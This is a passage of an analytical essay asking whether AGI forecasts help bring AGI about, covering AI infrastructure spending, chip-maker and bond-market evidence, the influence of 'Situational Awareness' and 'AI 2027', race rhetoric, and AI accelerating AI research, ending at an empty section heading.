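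OpenAI's revenue is about a fifteenth of what the four cloud companies are spending, but this comparison exaggerates the gap. The cloud companies also earn money from other AI developers, from businesses that rent their computers and from better-targeted advertising, and the equipment lasts for several years. It is fairer to compare revenue with what the equipment must earn each year. If the equipment loses a quarter of its value annually and investors want a 15% return, $730 billion of it has to bring in 40% of its cost, or about $290 billion a year after running costs. Equipment bought next year will add to that amount.

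Wachter and Wachter reverse this calculation to infer what managers expect. A company that wants to maximise its value should keep adding equipment until the last piece earns just enough to cover depreciation and the return investors require. If managers follow this rule, the amount they buy shows how productive they expect the equipment to be. Wachter and Wachter find that AI capital would have to become about 2.7 times as productive to justify the spending they estimate for 2027. Without the profits from such an increase, they say, the companies risk bankruptcy.

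A jump of that size would add about 5 percentage points to GDP by 2030, which is a very large effect for one technology but far less than people usually expect from AGI. Growth reaches 58 points in the researchers' most extreme scenario, but only because they assume further jumps of the same size. So even if we accept the method, the spending shows only that managers expect AI to become much more useful, not that they expect AGI. The method also assumes that managers have worked out what the equipment will earn. If they are copying their rivals, as Nadella's remark suggests, their spending reveals less about what they believe.

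### Why chip makers are harder to persuade

Chip makers have to commit to construction much earlier than cloud companies, which can slow their building within a year or so. A leading-edge chip factory costs tens of billions of dollars, takes two or three years to build and has little other use. TSMC, which manufactures most advanced AI chips, therefore plans new factories around its customers' forecasts and has to decide how much to trust them.

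Memory makers also face a collapse in prices if they all expand for the same boom, because their chips are more alike and buyers can switch between suppliers. They lost billions of dollars in 2023 after demand for phones and computers fell, which made them wary of the next forecast. Their plants take just as long to build. Micron started work on one in Idaho in 2023 and in late 2025 expected its first output in mid-2027.

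The best-known rejection of an AI company's forecast came from TSMC. According to The New York Times' *Behind OpenAI's Audacious Plan to Make A.I. Flow Like Electricity* (2024), Sam Altman told TSMC's executives that the world needed 36 new chip factories and more data centres, at a cost of $7 trillion. They found the idea so absurd that they began calling him a "podcasting bro". They considered even a few extra factories very risky.

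In January 2026 TSMC did decide to expand. It planned to invest $52–56 billion that year, up from about $41 billion in 2025. Its chief executive, C. C. Wei, told analysts that the decision made him nervous and that a mistake would be a disaster for the company. Wei had spent several months talking to the cloud companies that buy from TSMC's customers. They showed him evidence that AI was already helping their businesses, and he checked that they could afford what they were ordering. TSMC thus accepted a smaller forecast from companies with money and results, after rejecting a larger one from a company that could not pay for it.

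Samsung and SK Hynix, the two largest makers of memory chips, were more welcoming. In October 2025 they signed letters of intent with OpenAI, whose projected demand was up to 900,000 wafers (the silicon discs that manufacturers cut into chips) a month. Observers estimated this at around 40% of the world's output of the main type of computer memory. The letters don't oblige OpenAI to buy anything. Such an announcement can still raise chip prices within days, although it takes years to increase production. Memory prices rose steeply over the following months, and the announcement may have contributed by making other buyers hurry to secure supplies.

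This delay limits how much a forecast of early AGI can help make itself true. Wei said that TSMC's investment in 2026 would add almost nothing to supply that year and only a little in 2027, because it was meant for 2028 and 2029. If Lifland and colleagues are right that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, their forecast comes too late for anyone to build a chip factory in response. The chips available in 2027 depend mostly on decisions from 2023 to 2025, including TSMC's refusal to build on the scale Altman wanted. Companies that expect AGI soon can still move existing production from phones to AI, or finish data centres sooner. But more money doesn't always make data centre capacity available faster. Fitzgerald reports that Microsoft cut its spending forecast for 2026 by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late.

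### Do bond markets expect AGI?

Investors who buy government bonds have no reason to flatter an AI company, so their behaviour may reveal more than executives' statements do. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that if investors expected AGI soon, long-term interest rates would be high. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow, so lenders can charge more. People who expect AI to kill everyone have no reason to save either. Hope and fear therefore push interest rates in the same direction. In the simplest version of the theory,

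r = ρ + g/σ

Here r is the real interest rate (the rate after inflation), g is the growth of consumption, ρ measures people's impatience, and σ measures their willingness to move spending from one year to another. If ρ is 1% and σ is 1, growth of 1% a year gives an interest rate of 2%. If AGI raised growth to 30% a year, the interest rate would be 31%.

Chow and colleagues used inflation-linked bonds and surveys of professional forecasters, and found that real interest rates tend to be higher where forecasters expect more growth. They preferred bonds to shares because AGI's effect on share prices is unclear. Faster growth would raise companies' future profits, but higher interest rates would make those profits worth less today.

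Rates have stayed far below 31%. In an earlier online post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish pointed out that real rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low, and concluded that either AGI was a long way off or markets were badly underestimating it. Or investors may expect AGI but worry that it will leave them worse off. An investor who thinks AI may make her labour worthless has good reason to save. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes a paper by the economist Caleb Maresca. In his model, AGI raises growth from 2% to 11% a year while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. In Wachter and Wachter's model, the safe rate rises by only about half a percentage point. Low interest rates are therefore weak evidence that investors have dismissed AGI.

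A change in rates just after news about AI might be more informative. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, studied yields on American government bonds, meaning the yearly return a buyer gets by holding a bond until the government repays it. They looked at 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or xAI released a major model, and included several weeks on either side of each date because outsiders sometimes try a model before its release.

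Yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The simple theory predicts the opposite. To test whether this could be chance, Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years. With a window of 15 trading days on each side, and after a correction for testing many kinds of bond, the probability of so large a change by chance was 3.9%. With 30 days on each side it was 13.2%, which is too high to rule out coincidence.

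They then divided the releases using Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events. The median forecast for the arrival of general AI moved closer around 17 releases and further away around 13. Yields fell clearly around the 17 and hardly changed around the 13. In the shorter window, yields on long-term bonds also tended to fall most when the forecast date moved forward most. This is the most direct evidence that AGI timelines and the price of capital are connected, but it doesn't show that people on Metaculus influenced bond traders, since both groups may have been reacting to the same model.

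The size of the effect is hard to believe. In the simplest version of Andrews and Farboodi's model, a fall in yields means that people expect slower growth or a smaller chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance. The 30 releases together would have cut expected growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year, or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 2.9 points. It would be strange if better AI models had done either. Andrews and Farboodi also discuss other explanations, such as that AI may be enriching people with high savings, who then buy more bonds. The result didn't depend on any one release, but with only 30 events, other news could still have affected it. GPT-4 and the first Claude, for example, were released four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed.

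Björkegren (2025) repeated the study in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* with 47 models, including 23 "open-weight" ones that anyone can download and run. Bond yields fell by about 0.1 percentage points around the release of closed models and rose by about the same amount around open ones. Across all releases, the effect was roughly zero. Metaculus forecasts of AGI shifted similarly around both kinds of release, and Björkegren found no meaningful difference in yields between releases that shortened the forecast and those that lengthened it. If expectations of AGI were driving yields, it is hard to see why open models should have the opposite effect from closed ones. Investors may care more about who will profit from AI than about when AGI will arrive.

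Even if the fall in yields is real, it makes data centres only slightly cheaper to finance. Andrews and Farboodi found that borrowing costs for large companies also fell when timelines shortened, but a fall of 0.1 percentage points would save only about $300 million a year on $300 billion of debt. Around these releases, the share price of Nvidia, which designs most AI chips, moved much as it did around random dates. A model release also gives investors a product to examine as well as a reason to change their expectations. To isolate the effect of a forecast, researchers would have to study days when prominent forecasters changed their timelines and no company released anything.

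### Could present demand explain the spending?

Cloud companies explain their spending more simply, saying that customers want more computing than the companies can supply. Miller (2026), in *Alphabet, Microsoft earnings reveal surging AI demand as spending soars*, reports strong growth in both companies' cloud businesses in October 2026. Falling prices can also raise spending. If the price of using a model falls by 90% and people use it twenty times as much, they spend twice as much in total. A company that saw this happen would buy more chips whether or not its managers expected AGI.

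This explanation is enough for a large part of the spending. A chip that Microsoft installs and rents out right away may pay for itself within a few years even if AI models never improve again. Buildings and power connections last longer, and the company can use them for other kinds of computing. Leases that begin as late as 2031 depend on further growth in demand, but that growth could come from more people using models like today's.

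Other investments make sense only if AI becomes more capable. The clearest example is Safe Superintelligence, co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. By April 2025 it had raised about $3 billion while promising not to sell anything until it had built a safe superintelligence. It had no customers, so its investors can't have been responding to present demand. But $3 billion is about 0.4% of what the four cloud companies are spending in 2026. Large training runs also depend on expected capability, since developers pay for a model before they know how good it will be.

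Anthropic's commitment to spend roughly $800 billion on computing is harder to classify. Even spread over ten years, that is about $80 billion a year, well above OpenAI's present revenue. Anthropic needs enormous growth to pay for this, and probably better models, but a very good programming assistant might be enough. If so, the expectation of more capable models would justify the investment, even if they fell short of AGI.

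The two explanations also overlap, because AI laboratories are among the cloud companies' largest customers. Wachter and Wachter base their estimate of Amazon's 2027 spending partly on its contracts with OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's third-quarter figures imply costs of about $21 billion, of which its customers paid less than half. The rest had to come from investors or lenders. When a laboratory spends investors' or lenders' money on computing, the cloud company records a sale that may exist only because somebody believed a forecast.

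### Money that goes round

Some of the laboratories' investors are also their suppliers. In November 2025 Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and Microsoft up to $5 billion. Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft, running on Nvidia's chips. The two companies' investments could therefore cover up to half of Anthropic's purchase.

Such a deal can be sensible. Nvidia sells chips for far more than they cost to make, so it is in effect accepting shares in Anthropic in place of part of its profit. Anthropic gets working computers, unlike Ponzi's investors, whose money had no real business behind it. The danger is that other people take the order as independent evidence of demand. A chip maker that sees Nvidia ordering more can check with the cloud companies, as Wei did, and they can truthfully answer that the laboratories are buying. But if suppliers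 lent or gave the laboratories the money to buy, that answer is weaker evidence of independent demand.

Borrowing spreads the risk further. In its November 2026 financial stability report, the Bank of England estimated that the largest cloud companies would issue more than $305 billion of bonds during the year, over twice as much as in 2025. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) adds that this is about 8% of all bonds issued by companies with good credit ratings. Together with chip makers and data-centre operators, these companies are borrowing more than the British government.

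The Bank of England put the companies' total exposure at just over $4 trillion. This figure combines existing debt with leases, purchase commitments and guarantees that don't appear as debt in the companies' accounts, and is not an estimate of losses (Faisal, *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress*, 2026). The Bank called the financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that trouble in one area was becoming more likely to spread to others. It also thought that share prices were still high by some measures after recent falls and depended on AI earning the profits investors expected, according to a summary in the Hong Kong newspaper 信報 (*英國央行:AI借貸激增加劇金融體系風險*, 2026).

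Money raised on a promise can produce real progress. If OpenAI could have spent only what customers paid it in the third quarter, it would have had to cut its costs by about half, and would presumably have trained fewer models and run fewer experiments. Investors' money therefore probably sped up its research, whether the investors hoped for AGI or just a larger software business.

Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble*, models how such optimism could have a permanent effect on a whole economy:

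1. Investors overestimate the return on AI, so the value of AI companies rises.
2. High valuations lead companies to install more data centres and other equipment.
3. The equipment does work that people used to do, so more income goes to its owners, who save more of their income than workers do.
4. These extra savings eventually lower interest rates, which makes it affordable to keep a larger stock of equipment.
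5. Investors discover that returns are lower than they thought, and valuations fall.

If step 5 comes late enough, the economy keeps the equipment, and wages end up higher than before. If it comes too early, investment collapses and the economy returns to where it started. In the successful case, the optimists cause a lasting boom in AI but are still wrong about their own returns. Caballero's model shows that this outcome is possible, but it doesn't estimate how much equipment is enough. AI chips are also unlikely to leave a lasting legacy. Railways built in a bubble could carry trains for decades, but much of today's AI equipment will need replacing within several years, and companies will replace it only if it has been earning money.

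The same connections could work in reverse. If a laboratory's revenue stopped growing and investors refused it more money, it couldn't pay for all the computing it had reserved. Its cloud provider would be left with half-empty data centres and the debt that paid for them, and would order fewer chips. Nvidia would then lose sales, and its shares in the laboratory would lose value. Lenders might respond by charging every AI company higher interest, including those with paying customers. Laboratories would have less money for training and experiments, and AGI would probably arrive later than if the boom had continued.

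The slowdown might not last. If the collapse came in 2027, TSMC would probably still finish many of the factories it began paying for in 2026. Those factories would start producing chips in 2028 or 2029, when few companies wanted them, and a laboratory that had survived until then could buy compute very cheaply.

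## Do AGI timelines bring AGI nearer or delay it?

Few decisions to buy chips can be traced to one forecast, but some forecasts are famous enough that we know who read them and what those readers did next. The two best documented are an essay from June 2024 and a scenario from April 2025, both warnings that described AGI arriving around 2027. A warning can bring AGI nearer if readers conclude that it is within reach and that somebody else will build it first, or delay it if they conclude that everyone should slow down.

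### An essay and a hedge fund

Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in *Situational Awareness* (2024), two months after OpenAI fired him from its safety team, that "AGI by 2027 is strikingly plausible". He argued that between 2019 and 2023 OpenAI's models had gone from roughly a preschooler's ability to a smart high-schooler's, and that another jump of that size would follow by 2027 if compute and algorithms kept improving at the same rate. He also thought AI investment could pass $1 trillion a year by then. He expected the American government to run an AGI project like the Manhattan Project by 2027 or 2028, to stay ahead of China.

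Fortune (2025) reported that investors and technology founders shared the essay urgently and that national security officials passed it around. Ivanka Trump praised it on social media. An AI governance expert told the magazine that the ideas were already common wisdom inside the laboratories. If so, the essay did little to change what the laboratories believed and mainly spread their expectations to people with money and political power.

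When the essay came out, Aschenbrenner also launched a hedge fund with the same name. Its first backers included the investor Nat Friedman and the founders of the payments company Stripe. They are poor evidence of the essay's influence, because Friedman had reportedly contacted Aschenbrenner after reading one of his blog posts in 2023, and one of the Stripe founders had met him in 2021. Graham Duncan, a veteran investor, is better evidence, since he found the essay provocative and put his own money into the fund. In January 2025, when investors frightened by a cheap Chinese model sold technology shares, a major fund reportedly kept its shares after an analyst said, "Leopold says it's fine."

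By July 2026 the fund had grown to $45 billion (Roytburg, 2026, *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel*). It had bet mainly on electricity and computing capacity rather than on the companies that build models (Fortune, 2026). Someone who buys existing shares in a data-centre company pays the previous owner, so the purchase helps to build data centres only indirectly, by raising the share price and making it cheaper for the company to raise new money. The fund also owned part of Anthropic, and in July it tried to sell $3.5 billion of that stake. Even if the fund had originally paid that full amount to Anthropic, it would be about 2.5% of the $141 billion Anthropic had raised by October.

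The fund then suffered what Aschenbrenner himself compared to a bank run. It had borrowed three or four dollars for every dollar of its own. When traders began to doubt that AI spending would pay off, shares in some memory-chip makers fell by 30%. Rivals worked out what the fund owned and bet that it would have to sell. Its lenders demanded more collateral, so it did sell, which pushed prices down further. Within the month it had lost 67% of its value. By August it was making a new $400 million bet, according to *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s AI fund lost most of its value* (Stanciuc, 2026). The rivals' belief that the fund would have to sell helped to make itself true within days, but it was a belief about the fund's trades rather than about AI capabilities.

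The blog post *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* found that by May 2026 most of the predictions about technology and infrastructure in Aschenbrenner's essay had come true or were on course. Most of its political recommendations had not been followed. The laboratories hadn't merged, Congress hadn't provided trillions of dollars, and America had loosened its controls on chip exports instead of tightening them. If the essay had been making itself true, we would expect the opposite pattern, because officials who read it could change export controls much more easily than they could make models improve. Investment is a partial exception because it grew roughly as he predicted, but the cloud companies had paying customers and plans of their own. The essay probably brought AGI very slightly closer by making capital cheaper, but the effect is too small to see in the date.

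### "AI 2027" and its moving date

*AI 2027* is a month-by-month story in which AI takes over programming, then AI research, and becomes superintelligent within about a year. It has two endings: in one the race continues, and in the other people slow it down. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that they were aiming for accuracy and not recommending anything. Within a few weeks, nearly a million people had visited the website, and the team had given talks at Harvard and OpenAI. In May 2025, US Vice President JD Vance said in an interview that he had read it.

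The title made the forecast look firmer than it was. For the forecasters, 2027 was the single most likely year, but they thought AGI was more likely than not to take longer. They have since moved their dates in both directions:

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2027 the most likely year, medians somewhat later |
| November 2025 | AGI | Kokotajlo: around 2030 |
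| Early 2026 | AI that replaces a company's programmers | Kokotajlo's median: late 2029 |
| April 2026 | AI that replaces a company's programmers | Kokotajlo's median: mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Kokotajlo: 50% chance before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | All the forecasters: likely in 2027 |

The milestones differ, so the rows aren't all comparable. The shift of more than a year in early 2026 comes from *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) by the AI Futures Project, the group Kokotajlo and his co-authors belong to. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) had found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress during 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later raised this to about 75%. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) moved the dates only slightly, but added evidence on how much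 AI speeds up programmers at the laboratories and on AI companies' revenue. Revenue is a risky guide because if investors who expect AGI fund start-ups that buy AI services, their optimism raises revenue, and the forecasters may then mistake it for evidence that AGI is near.

These revisions allow a rough check on whether the group's forecasts affect the pace of research. If the effect were strong, progress should have slowed after the group moved its dates later at the end of 2025. Instead it sped up. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data with the company's permission. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. The forecasters shortened their timelines only after they saw signs of this speedup. The check isn't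 conclusive, because investors might take a year or more to react and probably listen to the heads of laboratories more than to a small research group. But it suggests that this group's feedback strength is close to zero and that its forecasts mostly follow progress.

### A flawed model with a plausible date

A computational physicist who blogs as titotal examined the calculations behind *AI 2027* in June 2025 and thought they were poor. The forecasters had used an earlier METR measure, the "time horizon", which is the length of task that an AI can complete reliably, counted in the time a skilled person would need. They started from 15 minutes and assumed that the horizon would first take about 4.5 months to double. On one of their two main curves, each later doubling took 10% less time than the one before. The doublings therefore take

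4.5 + 4.05 + 3.65 + … = 4.5/0.1 = 45 months

in total, however many there are. On this curve the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months. It would do so even if AI had started with a horizon of a billionth of a second, so the curve's latest possible date depends hardly at all on how capable AI was in 2025. titotal also objected that the forecasters had treated the 10% as exactly known, although the result depends heavily on it.

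Lifland checked the critique for factual errors before it appeared. He accepted some of it, dropped one of the arguments for the curve and released a version of the model in which the 10% could vary. He and his colleagues still defended the curve's general shape. They argued that an AI that can do anything a person can do has no longest task, so the horizon must at some point grow faster than any steady doubling would allow. This is a reasonable argument for some acceleration, but it doesn't show when the acceleration begins or justify the 10% figure.

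titotal worried that people were making serious decisions on the basis of a bad model. Some readers did report saving less money or putting off having children. These decisions could matter a great deal to the people who made them, but they don't affect when AGI arrives.

In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up AI research five months earlier than in the scenario. The forecast was badly supported, so its success could be a sign that it fulfilled itself, but there are more ordinary explanations. The forecasters also relied on their own judgement, and Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI, so they may have known things that their model left out. The laboratories had also planned to automate AI research long before the scenario came out. OpenAI announced in 2023 that it wanted to build an automated researcher to work on safety. There is no sign so far that *AI 2027*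 changed any laboratory's research or the date of AGI.

### Did warnings help to start the laboratories?

In February 2023 Sam Altman wrote that the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had probably done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. Yudkowsky had by then spent about two decades warning that AGI could kill everyone. According to Altman, he had got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding when few investors took AGI seriously, and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI.

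Other evidence supports parts of this. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, has said that he formed his view around 2001 of when AGI would arrive, after reading a book by Ray Kurzweil. He and Demis Hassabis met their first major investor, Peter Thiel, through the Singularity Summit, a conference that Yudkowsky's institute organised. Another early investor, the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn, had been alarmed by Yudkowsky's writing and wanted some influence over how DeepMind handled safety. Elon Musk also said he invested mainly to keep an eye on the technology.

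Google bought DeepMind in 2014, which alarmed Musk further. In May 2015 Altman emailed him to say that almost certainly nothing could stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be better if someone other than Google did it first. They founded OpenAI that December. In 2021 Anthropic was founded by a group who had left OpenAI partly because they disagreed with its approach to safety. Each new laboratory gave the others another competitor. A commenter in the forum discussion *Does Anthropic shorten timelines, by working on automatic AI research?* argues that Anthropic may contribute to the race mainly by putting pressure on OpenAI to release products with less safety testing.

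These warnings seem likely to have brought AGI closer, perhaps by a few years, though there is no way to test this. Without them, neural networks would still have succeeded in 2012, because Geoffrey Hinton and his students weren't acting on warnings about AGI. Google would still have hired them, and its researchers would probably still have invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, since they were largely trying to improve translation. But OpenAI was the first to bet heavily on making such models much larger, and it's less clear that Google would have done so as early. ChatGPT then led every large technology company to spend more.

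This is the best case that a forecast brought AGI nearer, but it is only partly about timelines. Altman's email to Musk gave no date. By his own account, he acted because he believed that AGI was coming whatever anyone did and that it mattered who built it. Altman also had a reason to exaggerate Yudkowsky's role, since the head of a laboratory benefits if his fiercest critic shares the responsibility.

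### Talking about a race

Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge distinguished three dangers in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018). A country might win an AI race and misuse its power. The race itself might lead competitors to neglect safety. And talk of a race could do harm even if there wasn't one, because it makes people less willing to share research or discuss risks with the other side, and can start the race it describes. The last danger works through a sequence much like the one that Biggs set out:

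1. American officials believe that China is racing to build AGI.
2. They support a faster American programme.
3. Chinese officials see the programme and start one of their own.

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made its top recommendation a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, written on the day of the announcement, called the commission's evidence threadbare. Commissioner Michael Kuiken later told Axios (2025) that everyone seemed to be heading toward AGI and that it was critical for the United States to get there first. His reasoning depends on what he expects others to do, like that of companies that buy chips because their rivals are buying them.

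Aschenbrenner had proposed a similar project five months earlier, and some people in the AI safety community blamed his essay for the recommendation. Washington officials were reading the essay, but nobody has shown that it influenced the commission. A commission whose job is to study competition with China might well have reached the same conclusion without it. Congress has not created the programme, so step 2 has happened only in part. Fortune quotes a former strategist in the effective altruism movement, many of whose members work on AI safety, as saying that the story of a race to AGI "becomes a self-fulfilling prophecy". This is possible, but one person's opinion is weak evidence for it.

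Vance's response to *AI 2027* shows how a warning can turn into an argument for speed. An interviewer asked him whether the American government could pause AI development if it became dangerous. Vance said he didn't know, partly because China might not pause too. He had read a scenario in which racing ends in disaster, but he worried about losing the race. Fortune reports that Aaronson, a computer scientist who had worked at OpenAI, had a similar concern about *Situational Awareness*. He said that people who wanted the United States to accelerate at all costs would use the essay, even if Aschenbrenner did not want this himself.

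Race rhetoric can also slow AI down. Since 2022 the United States has restricted the sale of advanced chips to China, largely because officials thought AI would matter to military power. The restrictions left Chinese laboratories with less compute, but they probably did little to delay the first AGI, because American laboratories were ahead anyway. They may even have helped the American laboratories by leaving more chips for American buyers. On balance the rhetoric has probably brought AGI somewhat nearer, mostly by making American officials reluctant to regulate. There is weaker evidence that it drives Chinese companies. Some, such as DeepSeek, say they want to build AGI, but they also compete with each other and with American companies for ordinary commercial reasons.

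### Where did the worried people go?

Short timelines have also moved people into work on safety. 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, announced in 2025 that it would concentrate on AGI because AGI might arrive by 2030. Its co-founder Benjamin Todd had made the case for that date in March, and has since concluded that he underestimated the speed of progress.

By the researcher Stephen McAleese's rough count, about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2025, up from about 400 in 2022. The count covers people in known organisations and doesn't show why they joined. ChatGPT, released at the end of 2022, probably persuaded more people that AI mattered than any forecast did. Surveys of AI researchers usually cover when they expect AGI, but not whether that expectation changed their jobs. There are only anecdotes about what led people to join laboratories to make models more capable.

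Anecdotes support both answers. Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly, and went on to publish forecasts. Avital Balwit, chief of staff to Anthropic's Dario Amodei, wrote the same year that she might have only about five more years of work before AGI ended employment as she knew it, but she stayed at the company. Working on safety doesn't necessarily delay AGI. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful to customers, whose payments then fund the next model.

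In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could cause human extinction, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026). David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, left soon afterwards and called the company's culture broken, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). Both objected to how their companies were behaving. That would be a reason to leave on almost any timeline, but it is more urgent if AGI is a year or two away. A few resignations won't slow a large laboratory much, and if the most cautious staff leave, those who remain may even find it easier to hurry.

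Public calls to pause or slow down have had little effect on the pace of AI development so far. In March 2023 more than 30,000 people signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of their largest models for six months, but no major laboratory did. Musk signed it and registered a new AI company, xAI, that same month. In September 2026 Amodei called on the industry to slow down because AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, as Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September, and the AI Futures Project has published proposals for how the United States could pace its laboratories.

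Warnings have had more influence on laws, but the laws passed so far hardly affect when AGI arrives, because those in Europe, California and New York don't limit how fast a laboratory may improve its models. AI products also helped bring these laws about. The European Union had been drafting its act since 2021, but turned to general-purpose models mainly after ChatGPT made them famous. The laws could still matter later, because a government that already receives safety reports could impose a slowdown more quickly than one starting from nothing.

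### When AI speeds up AI research

A laboratory can speed up because people believe in AGI, or because its present models help to build the next ones. The second process is a technical loop, in which a better model writes code and runs experiments faster, so developers finish a still better model sooner. Most of this speed-up would remain if every engineer at the laboratory decided that AGI was fifty years away but kept using the same tools, so by Biggs's test it isn't the result of a self-fulfilling belief.

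METR's assessment of Anthropic is the best evidence of how large this loop has become. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's researchers spent 11 weeks on the assessment and interviewed about 15 employees. They relied on an internal index that combines many tests, most of which have clear goals and answers that can be checked. Anthropic's models had been gaining about 15 points a year on this index and have gained about 29 since October 2025, according to *前OpenAI研究员改口* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese account of the findings. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the increase by October 2026. That would be about 11 of the extra 14 points, leaving about 3 for everything else, including new staff, better data and more money.

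The 80% estimate therefore roughly limits how much of the recent speed-up investors' growing enthusiasm could have caused. Without AI's help, the models would have been gaining about 18 points a year, up from 15. But this limit applies only to the change since October 2025, not to the earlier pace of 15 points, much of which may have been funded by people who believed in AGI.

These figures are uncertain. METR's statistical range for the speed-up is 1.5 to 2.8 times, and different assumptions about the difficulty of the tests widen it to between 1.1 and 2.9. Lorica notes that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other laboratories. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change, but outsiders can't check this, because METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid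 helping other developers go faster. AI also can't explain every acceleration, since Epoch AI found that three of four measures of ability had sped up earlier, apparently because of reasoning models.

The two processes can reinforce each other. Investors are more willing to pay for the chips on which AI does its research if they believe the loop will lead to AGI. Laboratories also choose to build models that are good at AI research in particular. In October 2025 Altman announced that OpenAI aimed to have an AI research intern by September 2026 and a fully automated researcher by March 2028. Such dates are more like the chip industry's roadmap than an outsider's prediction, because the company that announces them also assigns staff and compute to meet them, which it wouldn't do if it didn't believe automation was possible.

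A laboratory has a reason to make AI's effect on its research sound large when it talks to investors, and smaller when a high number would bring new obligations. Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 stated that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from July's models was low, but said these models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

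METR's findings were the main reason Lifland and colleagues moved their forecast to 2027. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up as large as the one they inferred from METR's report. They now give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In the same post, they call for an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement, because they think the companies are not on track to make such an AI safe. They would like the forecast to prevent what it predicts. But a laboratory's managers could see the same numbers as a reason to hurry, since a rival with the same tools may also be moving twice as fast.

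## Is a forecast danger less real if the forecast helped to cause it?

A warning about AGI can attract money to the laboratories trying to build it. Some critics conclude that AGI and its dangers are products of promotion, so nobody needs to take them seriously. *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, by O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities at University College Cork, comes close to this view. O'Sullivan argues that talk of superintelligence spread without broad agreement among experts, because a well-funded movement gave it money and access to power. Meanwhile, O'Sullivan says, governments neglect the harm AI already does, for example to warehouse workers whose every movement is set by software.

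### The argument from promotion

Written out in full, the critics' argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The belief that AGI is near and dangerous spread mainly because it brought its promoters money and influence.
2. It would have done so whether or not it was true.
3. The number of people who hold the belief is therefore no evidence for it.
4. There is therefore no good evidence for it.
5. AGI and its dangers are therefore unreal, and nobody needs to prepare for them.

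Money explains the recent spread of the belief better than its origin, because three of its early thinkers had no AI company to finance. O'Sullivan traces the idea to the mathematicians John von Neumann and Irving John Good, who in the 1950s and 1960s imagined machines that could improve their own design. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute starts with the novelist Vernor Vinge and criticizes later funders of AI for building business strategies on 1990s science fiction.

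Step 3 is sound if step 2 is true. Suppose a company has a 90% chance of announcing that AGI is near whether or not it is, because investors like the announcement either way. Then the announcement is no evidence that AGI is near. If the chance were only 45% when AGI was not near, the announcement would double the odds that it is, for example from 1 to 4 (a 20% chance) to 1 to 2 (a 33% chance). Real companies probably fall between these two cases, since a false forecast eventually damages their credibility somewhat. The belief of a thousand investors would add a lot of evidence if each had tested the technology, but it adds none if they all rely on the same announcement.

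Step 4 follows only if all the evidence comes from the promoters or from people they persuaded. In 2014 nearly all of it did. Anyone asking when human-level AI would arrive could consult the people who hoped to build it, the people who feared it, and surveys like Bostrom's, many of whose respondents came from the organisers' own conferences. No machine of the time was capable enough to test the claim.

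Even then, step 5 wouldn't follow, because a lack of evidence for a danger is a reason to be unsure about it, not to rule it out. O'Sullivan doesn't take this last step. Among other things, the essay proposes that developers should have to show a system is safe before they release it, and that countries should agree limits on the most dangerous research. Many people who fear AGI want the same things, and O'Sullivan says the case for them doesn't depend on whether AGI arrives.

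### Real in its consequences

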